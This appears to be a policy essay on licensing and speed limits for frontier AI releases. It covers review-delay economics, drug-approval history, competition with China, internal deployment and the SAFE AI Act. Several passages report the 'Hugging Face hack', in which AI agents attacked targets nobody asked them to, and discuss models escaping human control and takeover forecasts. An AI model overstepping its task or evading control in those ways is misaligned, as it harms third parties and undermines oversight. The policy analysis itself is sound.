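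The fourth case shows that a large possible catastrophe does not by itself justify an arbitrarily long review. Even with $10 trillion at stake, a 90-day review is better than a 180-day one, because testers find most of what they are going to find in the first 90 days. Only the value of time to adapt can justify waiting much longer. In the third case, though, a day of adapting is always worth more than a day of release, so by this formula the developer should never release the model. Anyone who wants a license to slow releases therefore has to explain what people will do with the extra time and when they will have had enough of it.

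Opponents of licensing usually think that b is high and a(R) is close to zero. They doubt that officials would find flaws the developer had missed. Supporters of a slowdown think that L and a(R) are high. Testing could settle part of this dispute. For example, a regulator could plant known flaws in models and count how many its reviewers found. But nobody can measure the loss from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

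### What delay has cost in other fields

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that new medicines often reached Britain years before the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag. One of his examples was practolol, a heart drug that he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its manufacturer withdrew the tablets from general use in the mid-1970s because they had damaged some patients' eyes. But later trials showed that similar drugs do save lives after a heart attack. American caution probably led to many avoidable deaths, while also protecting patients from a harmful drug.

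The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16 after the law passed. Some of the fall would have happened without the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where regulation was lighter.

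In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the shorter FDA reviews that followed the 1992 user-fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Because the FDA had hired more reviewers and kept its legal standard for approval, the estimate is good evidence for shortening queues but much weaker evidence for reducing testing.

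Thalidomide is the best-known case in which delay helped. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, partly because she was worried about nerve damage. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

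Kelsey's delay allowed enough time for evidence of the birth defects to arrive from countries that had not waited. An AI regulator could similarly learn from models released elsewhere, but only about faults that those models share with the one under review. If every country waited, nobody would gain this information.

Delay can also lead to deaths when a new product would replace something dangerous. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND compared two policies for automated cars. One would allow them on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and in some it saved more than half a million over 30 years.

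RAND's estimate depends on the early cars already being safer than human drivers, which is hard to establish. At the US rate of roughly one road death per 80 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The estimate is a good argument against waiting for near-perfection, but it doesn't justify releasing a product before anyone knows whether it is safer than the one it replaces.

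Delaying an AI model could also lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers find new treatments. If a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year arrives 30 days late, about 82,000 more people die. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this harm seriously, and recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But delaying a model does not always delay a cure, and the regulator could let medical researchers use the model during the review.

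### Competition and foreign models

Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objects to pre-approval mostly on competitive grounds. It contrasts AI development cycles, which developers often measure in months, with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review a new aircraft. But those years include the manufacturer's own ground and flight tests, so the comparison confuses elapsed time with review time, as the usual argument about robotaxis does.

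Castro's point about other countries is better. American reviews would not stop foreign companies from building frontier models, and attackers could download the open ones. If an equally dangerous open model appeared abroad six months later, keeping an American model off the market would prevent only six months of harm. This reduces L for attacks that any capable model could assist. Foreign competition matters less for a fault specific to one model, such as a tendency to evade human control.

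Castro would rather have the government improve cybersecurity, since attackers already exploit insecure code without advanced AI. But fixing that code also takes time, and giving defenders a new model a few weeks before everyone else would help them. Castro's remedy is therefore a reason to give a(R) some value.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If reviews ran in parallel, a 30-day wait would reduce the lead in publicly available models by 8% to 17%. The lead in training need not shrink, because developers can keep training during the review. For the same reason, a release license may do little to slow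 AI development.

### The case for a brake

Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

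Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face hack, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from one well-informed person with a large stake in the subject, and L in the formula depends heavily on whether he is right.

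Others in the industry share his view. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Within nine hours on September 12, the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Other technology leaders disagreed, and some bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

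The endorsements of a slowdown had no visible effect on releases that fall. In the 67 days after September 12, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released general-purpose models ten times, or about once a week, compared with once every eleven days over the whole year. The companies had probably finished or nearly finished many of these models before September. Still, the pace suggests that slowing releases would require a binding rule, not just a shared wish to slow down.

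Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC polling center conducted in late September. In that survey, 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought development was too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters in a separate poll that month said AI was moving too fast.

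About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. These answers weaken the claim that the public would reject any delay for fear of falling behind. But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs or data centers, and may still dislike waiting for a better model. The results show broad support for slowing AI in general, but they don't show how long a delay people would accept or whether they want licensing to impose it.

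Licensing also raises the question of who would control the pace of releases. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. A leading company could gain from rules that preserved its position. This is a good reason to leave the decision to a public authority, though Amodei's proposal could still be right even if it serves his interests.

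### Models that stay inside the company

If a license is required only for release, a developer's engineers can still use a new model to write code, run experiments and build its successor while officials review it. The public sees slower progress, but progress inside the company may be as fast as before.

The gap could even grow without reviews getting slower. If a review takes 30 days and a developer finishes a new flagship every 60 days, the public is half a generation behind. If AI then doubles the speed of research and the developer finishes a flagship every 30 days, the public will be a full generation behind. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate suggests that such a change is possible.

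A release license would slow development somewhat, because the company would earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. If a new flagship model brought in an extra $10 million a day, a 30-day review would cost its developer $300 million. A company that spent $10 billion a year on AI would notice the loss but could probably keep training on schedule. It might also do more research with some of the computing power it had set aside for customers.

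Whether a release license works as a brake depends on the risk. Criminals who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon mostly need access to the model, so delaying its release gives defenders time. But a model can escape human control before it is released, as the Hugging Face hack showed. A longer review before release could increase that risk if it encouraged the company to rely on powerful models that few outsiders had examined. It would also give thieves more time to steal a model that defenders could not yet use.

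Secrecy would also make time to adapt less valuable, because a bank, for example, can't prepare for abilities it has never heard of. If Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview secret, the organizations that used it to look for flaws in their software would have gained nothing from the two months before Fable 5 came out. A license meant to give society time to adapt should therefore require the developer to disclose a model's dangerous abilities at the start of the wait, at least to the people who have to defend against them.

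Congress could also require approval earlier. The SAFE AI Act, released as a discussion draft in the first week of December, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Amodei has proposed that the government or licensed testers be able to block a company's training as well as its releases.

Internal deployment is harder to define than release. Engineers have to run a model to test it, and they usually try out unfinished versions while training continues. A law could let them test the model but forbid them from using it for other work until evaluators approve it. That rule would not have stopped the Hugging Face hack, which happened during an evaluation, so companies would also need secure conditions for their tests.

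### Setting a speed limit openly

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them, and could enforce those limits. It could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

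The sponsors' public case for the bill has been more modest. When the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline in November, the three sponsors spoke of guardrails, outside checks and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention limits on growth. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, said companies should be able to show they had "done their homework" before a system went into wide use, which is an argument for testing. If Congress also wants to limit growth, it should say so, because a limit would slow even companies that had passed every test.

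The choice between limiting capabilities and limiting inputs is difficult. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure in advance, but progress does not depend on them alone. If the law allowed a developer to double its training compute each year, and better methods tripled what it got from each unit, its effective compute would grow sixfold. A limit on capabilities addresses the actual concern more directly, but a developer may find out only after training a model that it has exceeded the limit. The law would then need to specify whether and when the company could use the model internally.

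A waiting period is simpler. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation. Amodei suggests that a developer should initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that an agency should be able to lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

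In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each generation absurdly short. Assuming that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations and that all progress stops during each wait, he calculates that the policy gains 6 × 14 = 84 days.

Even this may overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build its next flagship with the newest model's help, and the newest model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the previous one does. During a 14-day wait, the company does as much work with the previous model as it would have done in 11.7 days with the newest, so it loses only 2.3 days per generation, or 14 over six. If the newest model makes research twice as fast, the loss is 7 days per generation,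 or 42 over six.

With the same 1.2-fold advantage, a 60-day wait would lengthen the development of the next flagship from 60 to 70 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 72 days, because the company would finish the next model before it was allowed to use the current one for research. Neither wait would add close to Amodei's extra year or two within a few generations.

But these waits would do more if AI research became much faster. If each new model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 models in sequence a year. That has little effect on companies that now finish about five flagships a year, but it would matter greatly if AI could design and train its own successor in two days. A 60-day wait would allow at most six models a year, and a 90-day wait four, which is close to the current pace. Amodei says he wants to prevent AI progress from "accelerating out of control",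 and his proposal makes more sense as a limit on future acceleration than as a way to slow companies today.

Such a rule would be easy to evade without outside supervision. A company could begin research with a version from late in training, before the waiting period started. It could also release several small improvements, each below the threshold for a significant advance. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research during the 14-day waiting period, but a method for finding errors in training can make a model more capable as well as safer. Evaluators inside the company would have to judge each project's purpose.

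Anthropic has also postponed the first large training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Unlike a release license, this directly slows the development of a new model. The company says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is hard to tell from the count how serious the issues were, but the work is an example of what a(R) is supposed to measure. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the length of the delay depends at least partly on how the work goes.

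Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's rivals could also continue while it waited. A legal speed limit would remove the advantage an American company gains by waiting less than its rivals, but it would not restrain China without an international agreement.

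Slow paperwork would be a worse way to slow AI releases than an explicit limit on their pace. A licensing queue grows when the regulator is short of staff, whether or not the risks have grown, and it delays safer models as long as more dangerous ones. Legislators who wanted delay would also have a reason to underfund the regulator, leaving it with fewer people to find real faults. If they later paid for more reviewers, they would speed up releases without having decided to.

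With an open limit, the government would have to state how long the wait is and why. Critics could ask whether the time was producing better defenses, and developers could challenge the rule in court. But the limit would be harder to enforce than a ban on unlicensed releases because a company's use of its own models, unlike a release, is visible only to insiders.

A speed limit would also need to take effect soon enough to matter. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At their current pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would each release seven or eight flagship models in that time.
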